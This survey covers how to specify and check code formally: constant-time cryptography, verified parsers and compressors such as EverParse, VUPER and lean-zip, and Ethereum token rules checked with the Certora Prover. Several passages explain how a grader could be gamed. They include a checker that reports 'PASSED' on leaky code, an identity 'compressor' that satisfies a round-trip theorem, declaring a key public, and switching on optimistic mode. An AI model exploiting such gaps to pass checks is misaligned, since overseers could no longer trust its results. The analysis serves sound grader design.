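The early-exit comparison fails this test. Suppose the received byte is 0 in two runs, and the secret byte is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second. Both runs load from the same two addresses, but only the second takes the exit branch.

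A leakage model determines what goes into the trace. Almeida and colleagues show why the choice matters with a routine that copies part of an array, starting at a secret position. The first version uses an if-statement to decide whether to copy each byte, so its branches reveal the position. The second version replaces the if-statement with bit masks, but it starts advancing through the output addresses only when it reaches the secret position, which an attacker who shares the processor's cache may be able to detect. It also uses a remainder operation, which can compile to a division whose time depends on its operands. The third version goes through every output address for every input byte and uses a mask to keep the right bytes. It leaks nothing under a model that includes branches, memory addresses and division operands, but copying 100 bytes out of 1,000 takes 100,000 inner steps instead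 of 1,000.

Sometimes a leak is harmless because it reveals only what the program will make public anyway. For example, a program that decrypts a message usually stops if the authentication tag is wrong. That branch depends on the secret key, but the program then outputs whether the tag is valid. Almeida and colleagues allow for such leaks by comparing only runs that also agree on the outputs declared public.

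The definition of constant-time execution is the same for every cipher, signature scheme, or other primitive. The grader only has to specify which inputs and outputs are public. For TEA, a small cipher, three lines declare the two pointers and the contents of the message block public, while the contents of the key remain secret.

A grader for cryptographic code needs to check both functional correctness and constant-time execution, because neither implies the other. The early-exit comparison and its repair return the same answer on every input, so no functional specification can distinguish them. A constant-time check alone would accept a comparison that always returns "equal".

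### Ways of checking it

A type system can check the property without comparing runs. It labels each variable public or secret, labels anything computed from a secret as secret, and rejects any branch or address that depends on a secret. This is fast, but it rejects some safe programs, such as one that branches on k XOR k, which is 0 for every key k. Taint analysis tracks secrets in much the same way but doesn't require the programmer to label every variable. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) presents CT-Prover, which tries a simple taint analysis first and a more precise one if that fails. For several real implementations, CT-Prover reached a result in under a second, while an older tool, ct-verif, hit a one-hour limit.

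Ct-verif, which Almeida and colleagues built, is more precise. It combines two copies of a program into a "product program" and gives them the same public inputs. Before each branch or memory access, it inserts an assertion that both copies leak the same value. For the early-exit comparison, with primes marking the second copy, the assertion is

(expected[i] ≠ received[i]) = (expected′[i] ≠ received′[i]).

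An SMT solver then looks for inputs that violate an assertion, such as the two secret bytes above. If none exist, the program is constant-time. Because both copies of a constant-time program must take the same path, the product has only as many paths as the original. Ct-verif can usually find the loop invariants itself, because they only require certain variables to be equal in both copies. Ct-verif took 8.3 seconds to build the product for a ChaCha20 implementation of about 10,000 lines in the verifier's language, and 1.9 seconds to verify it.

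Ct-verif checks LLVM's intermediate code after most optimizations, so its users still have to trust the last steps of compilation. They also have to trust the solver and the translation into the verifier's language. The prototype's leakage model omits division.

Binary-level tools examine the compiled machine code, so there is no need to trust the compiler. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) cites two such tools, Binsec/Rel and TIMECOP. Binsec/Rel executes the code symbolically, while TIMECOP monitors the code as it runs and therefore checks only the paths that the chosen inputs take.

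Mazzucato and colleagues prove the property for s2n-bignum's machine code in HOL Light, with routines for copying and modular inversion among their case studies. They add a list of events to the machine state, which records each load, store and branch. The prover can then supply a function f and show that every run produces the trace

f(public inputs).

Secrets cannot affect this trace, because f does not receive them. For the repaired comparison, f lists a length check, followed by two loads and a branch for each position. This proof concerns a single run, so most of it can be shared with the proof of functional correctness. It relies on the same trusted base as the library's other proofs, and it also assumes that the recorded events, which again omit division, capture everything relevant to timing.

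The programming language Jasmin moves the check back to the source code. Its compiler comes with a Rocq proof that it preserves constant-time behaviour, at least on a processor without speculation, as *SNIP* (2024) explains. One way to prove preservation is to show that the assembly code's trace can always be computed from the source's trace. Two runs with equal source traces then have equal assembly traces. Jasmin also leaves few decisions to its compiler. According to *The Last Mile* (2019), the programmer decides which variables are stored in registers and which in memory, and compilation fails if the variables do not fit. Users must trust the source-level checker, Rocq and the leakage model, but not the compiler's optimizations.

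### Compilers that put the branches back

Most cryptographic code goes through ordinary compilers, which don't distinguish secret data from public data. Suppose b is a secret bit and a programmer writes b·v1 + (1 − b)·v2 to choose between two values without branching. If the compiler infers that b is 0 or 1, it may replace the formula with a branch. The program still returns the same value, and even CompCert's theorem would allow the change, because it doesn't cover running time.

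*Breaking Bad* (2024) found that such leaks were widespread in cryptographic libraries whose developers had tried to avoid them. The compilers had turned bit masks into branches, split up complex conditions and added early exits to loops, so a compiler can in effect turn the repaired comparison back into the leaky one.

The security company Trail of Bits has written an LLVM extension that lets programmers mark a choice that the compiler must not turn into a branch. The changes were still under review in December 2025, according to the company's *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). However, a paper by Thomas Pornin, cited in Bernstein's *Fast, constant-time, correct* (2025), argues that constant-time coding is becoming infeasible in general. That argument is weaker for Jasmin and handwritten assembly, where no optimizer undoes the programmer's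 choices.

### KyberSlash: division by 3,329

In *KyberSlash* (2025), Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues describe two timing leaks in software for Kyber, the encryption scheme that became the standard ML-KEM. The official reference code had both. During decryption, it rounded each secret coefficient t, a number from 0 to 3,328, to a single bit. Kudelski Security's *The KyberSlash vulnerability and the Crystals Go library* quotes the line responsible, which amounts to

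t = (((t << 1) + 1664) / 3329) & 1.

If t is 1,000, for example, the program divides 3,664 by 3,329 and gets 1. On some processors, a division takes longer when the numbers have more significant bits. Here the number being divided ranges from 1,664 (11 bits) to 8,320 (14 bits). The second leak came from similar divisions during encryption. The *KyberSlash* website explains that these divisions matter because the receiver's program runs both decryption and encryption on secret data.

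The line computes the right bit, so it would have passed a proof of functional correctness. It would also have passed ct-verif's prototype, because it has no branch or memory address that depends on a secret.

Many compilers replace a division by a fixed number with a multiplication, but programmers can't rely on this. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* lists the results for a similar division. GCC produced a real division instruction for RISC-V at every optimization level, and for Arm and x86 when optimizing for size. Trail of Bits recommends writing the multiplication explicitly and checking it on every possible input. For Kyber, the formula

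((2t + 1665) · 80635) >> 28, keeping only the last bit,

gives the right answer for all 3,329 values of t. With 1664 in place of 1665, it would be wrong only for t = 2,497, which a test on random values could easily miss.

The replacement still assumes that multiplication takes the same time for all operands. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (Gu and Shacham, 2023) relies on an Arm processor mode called DIT for this kind of guarantee. Its compiler translates a constant-time version of WebAssembly into Arm code, and a separate program checks the result.

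### Speculative execution needs a stronger model

A processor often guesses which way a branch will go and starts executing instructions before it knows. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the memory it touched may remain in the cache. Consider this code, where i is public and the table has 16 public entries:

```
if i < 16:
    x = table[i]
    y = other[x]
```

If i is 20, the check i < 16 fails and the program skips both loads, so its ordinary trace contains no secret. But a processor that wrongly predicts i < 16 reads beyond the table. If the byte there belongs to a secret key, the processor uses it as an address, and an attacker may recover it from the cache. This is a form of Spectre attack.

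Speculative constant-time rules this out by including in the trace the instructions that run after a wrong guess. Two runs that differ only in secrets must have equal traces for every sequence of guesses. Programmers can meet the requirement by inserting instructions that stop speculation or mask values loaded after a wrong guess. *SNIP* cites an overhead of about 1% for recent protected Jasmin code, compared with about 20% for an earlier approach that required memory safety even during speculation.

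It is harder to prove that a compiler preserves this stronger property. When a compiler runs out of registers, it moves some values to memory, and each move adds a store and a load that the source-level check did not cover. During speculation, that load may return the wrong value. In Jasmin, the programmer handles such moves instead of the compiler, and *SNIP* reports that Arranz Olmos and colleagues have extended the preservation proofs to speculation for nine other compiler passes. But *dfence* (2026), which adds a new kind of speculation barrier to Jasmin, claims its guarantee only for source code and calls preservation by the compiler an active research topic.

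The constant-time definition is mathematically clean, but it does less well on Dodds's criteria of agreement and stability. New attacks on processors can force researchers to enlarge the leakage model, and code that passed under the old model then has to be checked again. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, found that academia and industry use "constant time" in different senses. He also found a leak when private keys are loaded, which happens outside the primitives, and confirmed it in OpenSSL and BoringSSL.

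### Little evidence on AI-written code

There is little evidence on whether AI-written cryptographic code is constant-time. *Secure Coding Drift in LLM-Assisted Post-Quantum Cryptography Development* (2026) argues that such code may work and still leak secrets through timing, but does not measure this. CryptoProver's proofs do not cover side channels.

The experiments closest to testing whether AI-written cryptographic code runs in constant time measure other mistakes. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) evaluated 240 encryption programs generated by three older models, including GPT-4o. Only 23.3% compiled, and 57% of those broke at least one of nine security rules, for example by reusing a nonce. None of the rules concerned timing. The prompts also told the models to use existing libraries for the ciphers, so the programs'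 timing would depend largely on human-written library code.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 cryptographic tasks in Python, some of which involved side channels. GPT-4o judged the answers by reading them, and was about 86% accurate on a sample that experts audited. A reader can spot an early exit in the source, but not a branch or division that appears only when the program runs.

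AI agents can already use a constant-time checker, which Trail of Bits offers as a plugin for Claude Code. The checker compiles a file and searches the result for risky instructions, and the agent then decides which of them handle secrets. The checker does not track data, so it flags a division of a public message length just as it flags a division of a key. It also reports "PASSED" when it has found only warnings, and early-exit comparisons count as warnings. Training that rewarded a "PASSED" result would therefore reward the leaky tag comparison.

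Public examples of graders or training runs that use these tools are hard to find. ct-verif took ten seconds to check ChaCha20, which would be fast enough for many submissions. The grader would have to fix the list of public inputs, because a submitter could otherwise declare the key public and pass with any code. It would also have to fix the compiler, its settings and the processor, or check the machine code directly. Models that have not learned to write constant-time code might score poorly at first, since Almeida and colleagues found little value in running ct-verif on code whose programmers had not aimed for constant time.

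## Parsers and serializers: EverParse, lean-zip and the round-trip property

A serializer turns a value into bytes that a program can store or send, and a parser turns the bytes back into a value. Attackers often target parsers because parsers read untrusted input. Parsers are convenient to grade because a grader can state two useful properties for any format without knowing what the bytes mean.

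Let serialize(v) be the bytes for the value v, and let parse(b) be the value that the parser reads from the bytes b, or an error. The round-trip property is

parse(serialize(v)) = v for every value v.

It follows that two different values never share an encoding, because the parser could return only one of them. The converse property, non-malleability, allows each value only one encoding that the parser accepts:

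if parse(b) = v and parse(b′) = v, then b = b′.

When both properties hold, serializing a parsed value gives back the original bytes. If parse(b) = v, the round-trip property gives parse(serialize(v)) = v. So b and serialize(v) are both accepted encodings of v, and by the other property they must be equal.

### A number with two encodings

Many formats save space with variable-length integers. In one common scheme, each byte holds seven bits of the number, lowest bits first, and its top bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 is 44 + 2·128, so the first byte holds 44 with the top bit set (AC in hexadecimal) and the second holds 2 (02).

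Zero is encoded as the single byte 00. However, a parser that applies only these rules also reads 80 00 as zero, because the first byte holds 0 and indicates that another byte follows, and the second byte also holds 0. The round-trip property still holds if the serializer always writes 00, but non-malleability fails. A programmer can fix this by making the parser reject any encoding of two or more bytes that ends in 00. The last byte of a multi-byte encoding then always contains the number's highest nonzero bit, so the number determines the encoding's length and the value of each byte.

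Double encodings cause trouble when a program signs or hashes bytes but acts on values. Suppose a payment service parses each order, serializes it again and checks the signature against the result. To avoid paying twice, it stores a hash of each order's bytes as received. An attacker copies a signed order and changes a 00 to 80 00. The order still passes, because the service turns 80 00 back into 00 before checking the signature. But the hash is new, so the service pays again. If the service instead checks the signature against the received bytes, a genuine signature fails when a relay has parsed 80 00 and written 00.

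### From a format description to verified code

EverParse, a library and code generator written in F*, produces verified parsers in C. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) describes its two layers. The first consists of simple mathematical functions that define the format. Each takes a sequence of bytes and returns either an error, or a value and the number of bytes used. EverParse accepts such a function as a parser only with a proof that it is non-malleable.

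EverParse builds parsers for larger formats by combining smaller ones. Given parsers p1 and p2, it can build one that parses a pair of values by running p1 and then running p2 on the rest of the input. This parser is non-malleable if p1 and p2 are. If two inputs both parse to (v1, v2), p1 must have consumed the same bytes in each. So p2 starts at the same position in both and consumes the same bytes too.

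The round trip for pairs also requires that p1's result not depend on the bytes after the ones it uses. A parser that reads to the end of the input breaks this condition. It can read back v1 alone, but when v2 follows, it reads the bytes of both as one value.

The second layer contains the code that runs. A validator, for example, reads an array in memory and returns either the number of bytes the format occupies or an error. Its proof shows that it succeeds exactly when the mathematical parser does. F* merges the small functions into one program and translates it into ordinary C.

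EverParse's users can describe a format in a language called 3D, which looks like C's notation for data structures:

```
typedef struct _Reading {
  UINT8  sensor { sensor < 16 };
  UINT32 value  { value <= 1000 };
} Reading;
```

The generated validator accepts an input only if it has at least five bytes, the first is below 16 and the next four form a number no greater than 1,000. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) used a 245-line description written in 3D to generate about 4,000 lines of verified C. The SMT solver Z3 completed the proofs automatically. The trade-off is that EverParse's parsers can only move forward through the input, so they cannot go back and try another reading. Microsoft uses parsers from formally proven generators in its operating system and cloud infrastructure, mainly to check network packets.

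As with Fiat-Crypto, the code is correct by construction, so an AI system would write the description instead of the parser. The system could get the description wrong without breaking any proof. In 3D, UINT32 means a number stored lowest byte first, and UINT32BE means highest byte first. If a sensor sends the highest byte first, the description above makes the validator read 00 00 00 01 as 16,777,216 and reject it, although the sensor sent 1. The description needs checking against the published format or real messages.

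### CBOR, CDDL and COSE

Ramananandro and colleagues also built PulseParse, which extends EverParse to formats whose values can contain values of the same kind. One such format is CBOR, a binary relative of JSON, in which arrays can contain other arrays. In CBOR, the byte 0x81 begins an array with one element. If an attacker sends a million of these bytes in a row, a parser that calls itself for each level of nesting may run out of stack space and crash. PulseParse generates code that uses the same amount of stack space however deep the nesting is.

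PulseParse's proofs use separation logic, which tracks which parts of a program may use which parts of memory. Given an array that holds a serialized pair, PulseParse can return a pointer to each component in the array without copying anything. The caller may use both components, and regains the whole array by giving them up. EverParse's proofs had to calculate positions within the array.

CBOR has the same problem as the variable-length integer, because 00 and 18 00 both stand for zero. The standard also defines a deterministic encoding that allows only the shorter form. Ramananandro and colleagues were the first to prove that this encoding is non-malleable. EverCBOR, their verified library in C and Rust, is competitive in speed and memory use with two common unverified libraries.

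Protocol designers use a schema language called CDDL to specify which fields a CBOR message has, and a careless schema can make the format ambiguous. Suppose a schema allows either a count, which is any integer, or an error code, which is an integer below 10. The count 5 and the error code 5 then have the same bytes, so the round-trip property must fail for one of them. The team's tool EverCDDL first proves that a schema is unambiguous and non-malleable, then generates a verified parser and serializer for it.

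They tried the tool on COSE, a standard for signed objects that vaccine certificates use, and on a protocol for secure booting. Both schemas needed changes before the proofs succeeded, so even a standard with a machine-readable schema may not be ready for use as a formal specification. The finished COSE library calls HACL* for the cryptography. The library's theorem covers the whole signing operation and guarantees that the signature in the object is the signature of exactly the intended bytes under the given key.

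### VUPER: parsers for mobile networks

Some formats cannot satisfy strict non-malleability because old programs have to read messages from new ones. Mobile networks describe their messages in a language called ASN.1 and often encode them by rules called UPER, which use as few bits as possible. A number from 1 to 8, for example, takes three bits. The ASN.1 standard explains the rules in prose and has no precise reference implementation. *VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes UPER in Rocq and presents a compiler that turns ASN.1 definitions into verified parsers and serializers.

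Their example is a 33-bit message that a T-Mobile network sent to a phone:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The message contains extensions |
| 0010 | Only the third of four optional fields is present |
| 101 | Its value is the sixth of six choices |
| 0000001 | There are two groups of extensions |
| 10 | Only the first group is present |
| 00000001 | The group takes up one byte |
| 10 | Only the first of its two fields is present |
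| 001 | The value of that field is 2 |
| 000 | Padding |

A phone built for an earlier version of the 5G standard doesn't recognize the extension. It reads the third field, uses the length to skip the extension, and continues. If it serializes what it has decoded, it writes only 0 0010 101. This differs from the original message, even though the phone has done what the standard requires.

VUPER therefore proves two versions of the converse property. Serializing the parsed value must return the original bits if the message has no unknown extensions; otherwise, the parsed value only has to be serializable. An old phone can satisfy only the weaker version, under which messages with different unknown extensions can parse to the same value. A protocol that signs such messages would have to sign the original bits.

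VUPER's parser takes on average four times as long to run as parsers written in C. Zhou and colleagues intend it as a test oracle, a program whose answers serve as the standard for others. They generated altered 5G and vehicle messages and compared VUPER's results with those of 11 other parsers. Four of these were commercial, including two from the radio processors of phones. They found 20 types of inconsistency, including cases where a parser accepted values outside the permitted range or corrupted values. They used some of these defects to build four attacks on two widely used open-source network programs. Some attacks crash the service, and others make it use the wrong cryptographic settings.

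When VUPER and another parser disagree, the error could be in VUPER. Its round-trip proofs show that its parser and serializer are consistent with each other, but both could implement the same misreading of UPER. The working attacks confirm that at least some of the 20 types are real errors in the other parsers. Comparison with VUPER could also be used to grade an AI-written UPER parser, but only on the messages tested.

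### lean-zip: an AI rewrite of zlib

zlib is a C library for compressing data that countless programs contain. Its main format, DEFLATE, replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter bit patterns, known as Huffman codes. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, the project's website, the specification of DEFLATE has been an official RFC, like that of ChaCha20, since May 1996.

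*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, de Moura's colleague at the nonprofit that develops Lean. An AI agent based on Claude converted zlib into a Lean version called lean-zip, with little human guidance and no special tools. The agent first wrote a readable version of the format, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved properties of the code. When de Moura published the essay in February, the agent was still working on a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

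Its main theorem is a round trip. For every compression level and every input x shorter than 2^30 bytes (1 GB),

decompress(compress(x, level)) = x.

The agent also proved the round-trip property for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, another file format built on DEFLATE. De Moura calls the 1 GB limit an artifact of the proof. The agent had given its functions "fuel", a counter that falls at each step so that Lean can check that they terminate, and the limit ensures that the fuel suffices. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) present the theorem without a fixed limit. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers every input that fits within it.

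### An encoder that copies its input

The round-trip theorem does not mention DEFLATE. Consider these two functions:

compress(x, level) = x

decompress(b) = b

They satisfy the theorem for every input and are non-malleable. But they never make a file smaller, and no other program could read their output as DEFLATE. A training process that used the theorem as its only specification would reward this pair.

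lean-zip clearly does more than copy, since it passes zlib's tests. The theorem could still miss subtler mistakes, because it constrains the decompressor only on files that its own compressor writes. DEFLATE has three kinds of block, one with uncompressed data and two with Huffman codes. A compressor that wrote only uncompressed blocks could satisfy the theorem together with a decompressor that misread the other two.

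To rule this out, someone has to formalize the standard itself. Let D(b, x) mean that, by the rules of DEFLATE, the bytes b are a valid encoding of x. D has to be a relation, because DEFLATE allows many encodings of the same data and each compression level may choose a different one. For the same reason, no correct DEFLATE decompressor is non-malleable. The specification then has two parts:

- D(compress(x, level), x) holds for every x and every level.
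- decompress(b) = x exactly when D(b, x) holds.

The round trip follows because the first part requires compress(x, level) to be a valid encoding of x, and the second requires decompressing any valid encoding of x to return x. The copying functions fail this specification because most files are not valid encodings of themselves. The specification still accepts a compressor that puts everything into uncompressed blocks, so a grader would also have to measure output size.

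De Moura's accounts of lean-zip mention no theorem of this kind. He relies on the test suite to show that the Lean version behaves like zlib. Senjak (2018) had already formalized the DEFLATE standard in Rocq, tested the formalization, and proved that a compressor and a decompressor are inverses. Anyone who writes such a definition has to settle questions that the standard leaves open. Nayuki collected such cases in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* while writing a decompressor from the standard alone.

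### Four properties of a Zstandard table

An intermediate option is to prove selected facts about a format. Zstandard, a newer compression format, decodes some of its data with a table of numbered states. Each state has a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a baseline to which the decoder adds those bits to get the next state. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean that builds this table by the procedure in the standard. Several language models proved four properties of the table within about 20 minutes:

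- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
- Reading a state's bits always leads to a valid state.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In a small table with 16 states, for example, the symbol B has five:

| State for B | Bits to read | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
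| 15 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 to 15 |

The ranges cover all 16 next states without overlap. The compressor works backwards from the end of the data, so it needs this property to find the state for B that comes before a given next state.

These properties specify more of the format than the round-trip property does, but they still do not define it. State 0 in this table belongs to the symbol A. If a programmer swapped the entries for states 0 and 2, all four properties would still hold, but a decoder starting in state 0 would output B instead of A. The standard's three sample tables, which ImperialViolet used as unit tests, should expose such an error. A proof that the code always builds the same table as the standard's procedure would rule it out, much as HACL*'s theorem rules out deviations from the specification for ChaCha20.

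The models had to change the table-building code to make it easier to verify, and the finished decompressor is ten times slower than the ordinary one. Proofs about fast decoders already in use tend to cover less. For example, De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, mentions that Jonathan Protzenko of Google proved that an array access without a run-time check in a Rust decoder for JPEG XL images always stays within bounds.

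### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes looked for errors in lean-zip by fuzzing it, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The blogger asked Claude to find vulnerabilities, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it would not know the code had been verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib. It found no memory fault in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

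The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping, and computes this sum in 64 bits. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows the operating system to write up to 2^64 − 1 bytes there. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow if its listed data size is 2^64 − 1 bytes. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a fix was awaiting approval as of the post's last report on it.

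The second bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which has no theorems about it. The reader takes the size of the compressed data from the ZIP file's header and tries to reserve that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. If the header gives a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program crashes. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. A one-line constraint in a format description could have required the same check.

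Both bugs are in the trusted base or outside the verified part, like the bugs that Csmith found in CompCert. The absence of memory faults in the verified code is weaker evidence of the round-trip theorem's value than it may appear, because Lean already rules out most memory faults in programs without theorems. It requires either a proof or a run-time check that the position exists for each array access. kirancodes reports crashes and memory faults, not wrong output, so a decompressor that misread a rare kind of block would have passed unless it also crashed.

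### Why PDF has no agreed specification

Dodds lists parsers among the systems that are easy to formalize, but PDF as one that is not, even though the PDF Association maintains a standard, many programs read the format, and example files are plentiful. Galois spent several years formalizing PDF in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language called DaeDaLus to do it. By Dodds's account for Galois, the resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor captured what they ought to do.

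He blames the incentives of PDF reader developers. When a file doesn't open, users tend to blame the reader, not the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Programs that produce PDFs then have little reason to follow the standard closely. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly conform and some are clearly malicious, but for most, nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

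A grader for PDF readers could enforce the written standard, but it would reject readers that open nonconforming files, even when users expect those files to open. It could instead require the same behaviour as existing readers, but these handle the same file differently. Digital signatures don't resolve these differences, because two people can verify the same signed bytes and see different documents.

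The mobile-network parsers that VUPER tested also disagreed with one another, and some accepted values they should have rejected. But UPER's rules let developers recognize this leniency as a bug and fix it. PDF developers, by contrast, have treated leniency as a feature for so long that a strict reader would fail on many of the files in circulation.

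## Ethereum contracts: token standards, the Certora Prover and bytecode proofs

Tolerating faulty input is useful in a PDF reader, but it can lose users' money in a smart contract. A smart contract, or contract, is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money, and it runs when someone sends it a transaction. On the Ethereum blockchain, most programmers write contracts in the language Solidity. A compiler turns the source into bytecode for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a processor that the participating computers simulate in software.

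*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) gives several reasons why contracts suit formal specification. A contract's bytecode cannot change after deployment, so one proof holds for as long as the contract exists. The bytecode is at most 24 KB, and the EVM has a mechanized semantics. The money at stake can also justify the effort of a proof about a single program. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) reports that flaws in contracts have caused losses of more than $6 billion. Most losses from attacks came from errors in a contract's own logic, which tools that look for common bug patterns tend to miss.

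Many contracts also share an interface, so one set of rules can grade all of them.

### What ERC-20 fixes and leaves open

The best-known shared interface is for tokens, interchangeable units of value. A token contract records how many tokens each address owns. An address identifies a user or a contract. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the functions that a token contract should offer so that wallets and exchanges can work with any token. For example, balanceOf returns the balance of an address, totalSupply returns the number of tokens in existence, and transfer moves tokens from the caller to another address.

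The standard fixes the names of these functions and the types of their arguments, but it specifies less about their behaviour. Every transfer must emit a Transfer event, a log entry that programs outside the blockchain can read. A transfer "should" fail if the caller has too few tokens, which is weaker than "must". The standard doesn't specify who may create tokens or what happens when users transfer tokens to themselves, and it doesn't require the balances to add up to the total supply.

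The rule that the total supply equals the sum of all balances may have seemed too obvious to write down. Argot's tutorial *A First Look* describes the total supply as that sum. RareSkills, a firm that trains contract programmers, calls any violation of the rule a fundamental flaw.

A contract can also follow the standard exactly and still let someone spend more of a user's tokens than the user intended. The function approve lets another address spend up to a given number of the caller's tokens, and a new call overwrites the old limit. Suppose Alice has approved 100 tokens for Bob and lowers the limit to 50. If Bob spends 100 before the change and 50 after it, he gets 150. Vogelsteller and Buterin ask wallets to set the limit to zero first, but say that the contract itself shouldn't enforce this.

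To grade tokens formally, someone has to turn the standard and its unwritten assumptions into exact rules. Let bal(a) be the balance of address a before a call, and bal′(a) its balance afterwards. The transfer rule says that after a successful transfer of v tokens from a to a different address b,

bal′(a) = bal(a) − v and bal′(b) = bal(b) + v,

and all other balances stay the same. The supply rule says that at all times,

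the sum of bal(a) over all addresses a = totalSupply.

### A transfer to oneself

The following code looks reasonable:

```
newFrom = balances[from] - amount
newTo   = balances[to] + amount
balances[from] = newFrom
balances[to]   = newTo
```

The code works whenever `from` and `to` are different. Suppose Alice has 100 tokens and transfers 40 to herself. The code computes `newFrom` = 60 and `newTo` = 140, stores 60, then overwrites it with 140. Alice has gained 40 tokens, and she can repeat the transfer to gain more. Correct code subtracts 40 from the stored balance first, then reads the new balance of 60 and adds 40, which gives 100 again.

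The transfer rule above misses the bug because it covers only transfers between different addresses. Without that restriction, the rule would require Alice's new balance to be both 60 and 140 when she transfers to herself, so even correct code would fail. *ERC20 Example*, from the documentation of the verification company Certora, shows one of its own rules failing this way. A complete rule needs a separate case saying that a transfer to oneself leaves the balance unchanged. The code above fails that case because it leaves Alice with 140 instead of 100.

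The supply rule catches the bug even though it isn't specific to self-transfers. If Bob has the other 50 tokens, the total supply is 150, but the balances add up to 190 after Alice transfers 40 to herself. However, the supply rule alone would not catch a transfer function that takes the 40 tokens from Bob instead of Alice. Neither rule would catch a function that always fails, so a grader also needs a rule specifying when a transfer must succeed.

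In September 2020, an attacker exploited this bug in iToken, a token contract of the lending platform bZx. 昏鸦 (2020), in the Chinese-language analysis *DeFi 项目 bZx-iToken 盗币事件分析*, quotes the code, which reads both balances before it writes either. Reading the recipient's balance after writing the sender's would have fixed the bug. According to Milo (2020), in *Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing*, the attacker gained control of over $8 million, and two security companies had missed the bug in an audit that took 19 person-weeks. The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million* reports that the attacker returned the money after getting caught. Either the supply rule or a transfer rule with a case for self-transfers would have exposed the bug.

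### Checking rules with the Certora Prover

The Certora Prover is a commercial tool that automatically checks rules like these, written in a specification language called CVL. Certora's *Understanding gaps between high and low level code* explains that the Prover analyses the bytecode, although rules and results usually refer to the source. The Prover combines the bytecode and a rule into a logical formula, and SMT solvers search for a starting state and inputs that break the rule. For the faulty transfer function, they could return the case in which Alice sends 40 of her 100 tokens to herself.

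No program can add up the balances of 2^160 possible addresses, so the supply rule needs a running total. RareSkills teaches how to keep one in a ghost variable, which exists only in the specification. A hook, a piece of specification code that runs at every write to the table of balances, subtracts the old balance from the ghost variable and adds the new one. In the example, the ghost variable starts at 150. When the faulty function stores 60, it falls to 150 − 100 + 60 = 110. When the function stores 140, it rises to 110 − 60 + 140 = 190, which differs from the total supply. The Prover has to show that the ghost variable equals the total supply after deployment and that every function keeps them equal.

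To finish in an acceptable time, the Prover simplifies the program, and some simplifications cause false alarms. For example, it may start from a state that the contract can never reach. One rule in Certora's *ERC20 Example* requires the total supply to be at least as large as a user's balance after the contract creates tokens for that user. The Prover could start with a supply of 0 and a user who already owns 10 tokens. Creating 5 more gives a supply of 5 and a balance of 15, so correct code fails the rule. A precondition can exclude such impossible states, but it can also exclude a real bug. Anyone who silenced the false alarm about self-transfers by requiring the sender and recipient to have different addresses would have missed the iToken bug.

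Certora's *Prover Approximations* warns that other simplifications can also make the Prover pass faulty code. According to Certora's *Loop Unrolling*, the Prover replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The default is one copy if the number of rounds isn't obvious from the code. The Prover normally reports a violation if any input needs more rounds than that, but in "optimistic" mode it ignores those inputs. In the documentation's example, a function counts up to n in a loop and returns n. With two copies of the loop body, optimistic mode accepts the rule that the result is always less than 5, although the function returns 5 for n = 5. The Prover treats hashes of data of unlimited length similarly. The user can set a maximum length and choose whether the Prover checks that limit or assumes it.

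The Prover has also reported a false property as true for a contract without any loops. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) describes a small bank contract that lets users withdraw their deposits. The property is that a successful withdrawal changes nobody else's credit. But when the bank sends money to another contract, that contract's code runs before the withdrawal finishes. Suppose contract A withdraws 10 coins and its code forwards one to contract B, which deposits it in the bank. B's credit then rises from 0 to 1 during A's withdrawal, so the property is false, although nobody loses money.

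A passing result therefore depends on the rule, its preconditions, the Prover's settings and its model of the outside world. As with constant-time checkers, a grader has to set all of these in advance, or a submitter could get faulty code to pass by turning on the optimistic mode.

### Reusing rules across tokens

Slides from Certora show a table in which the same rules apply to five tokens. One rule is that nobody can destroy the tokens of an arbitrary account, and another is that nobody can transfer tokens without authorization. None of the rules depends on how a particular token stores its balances.

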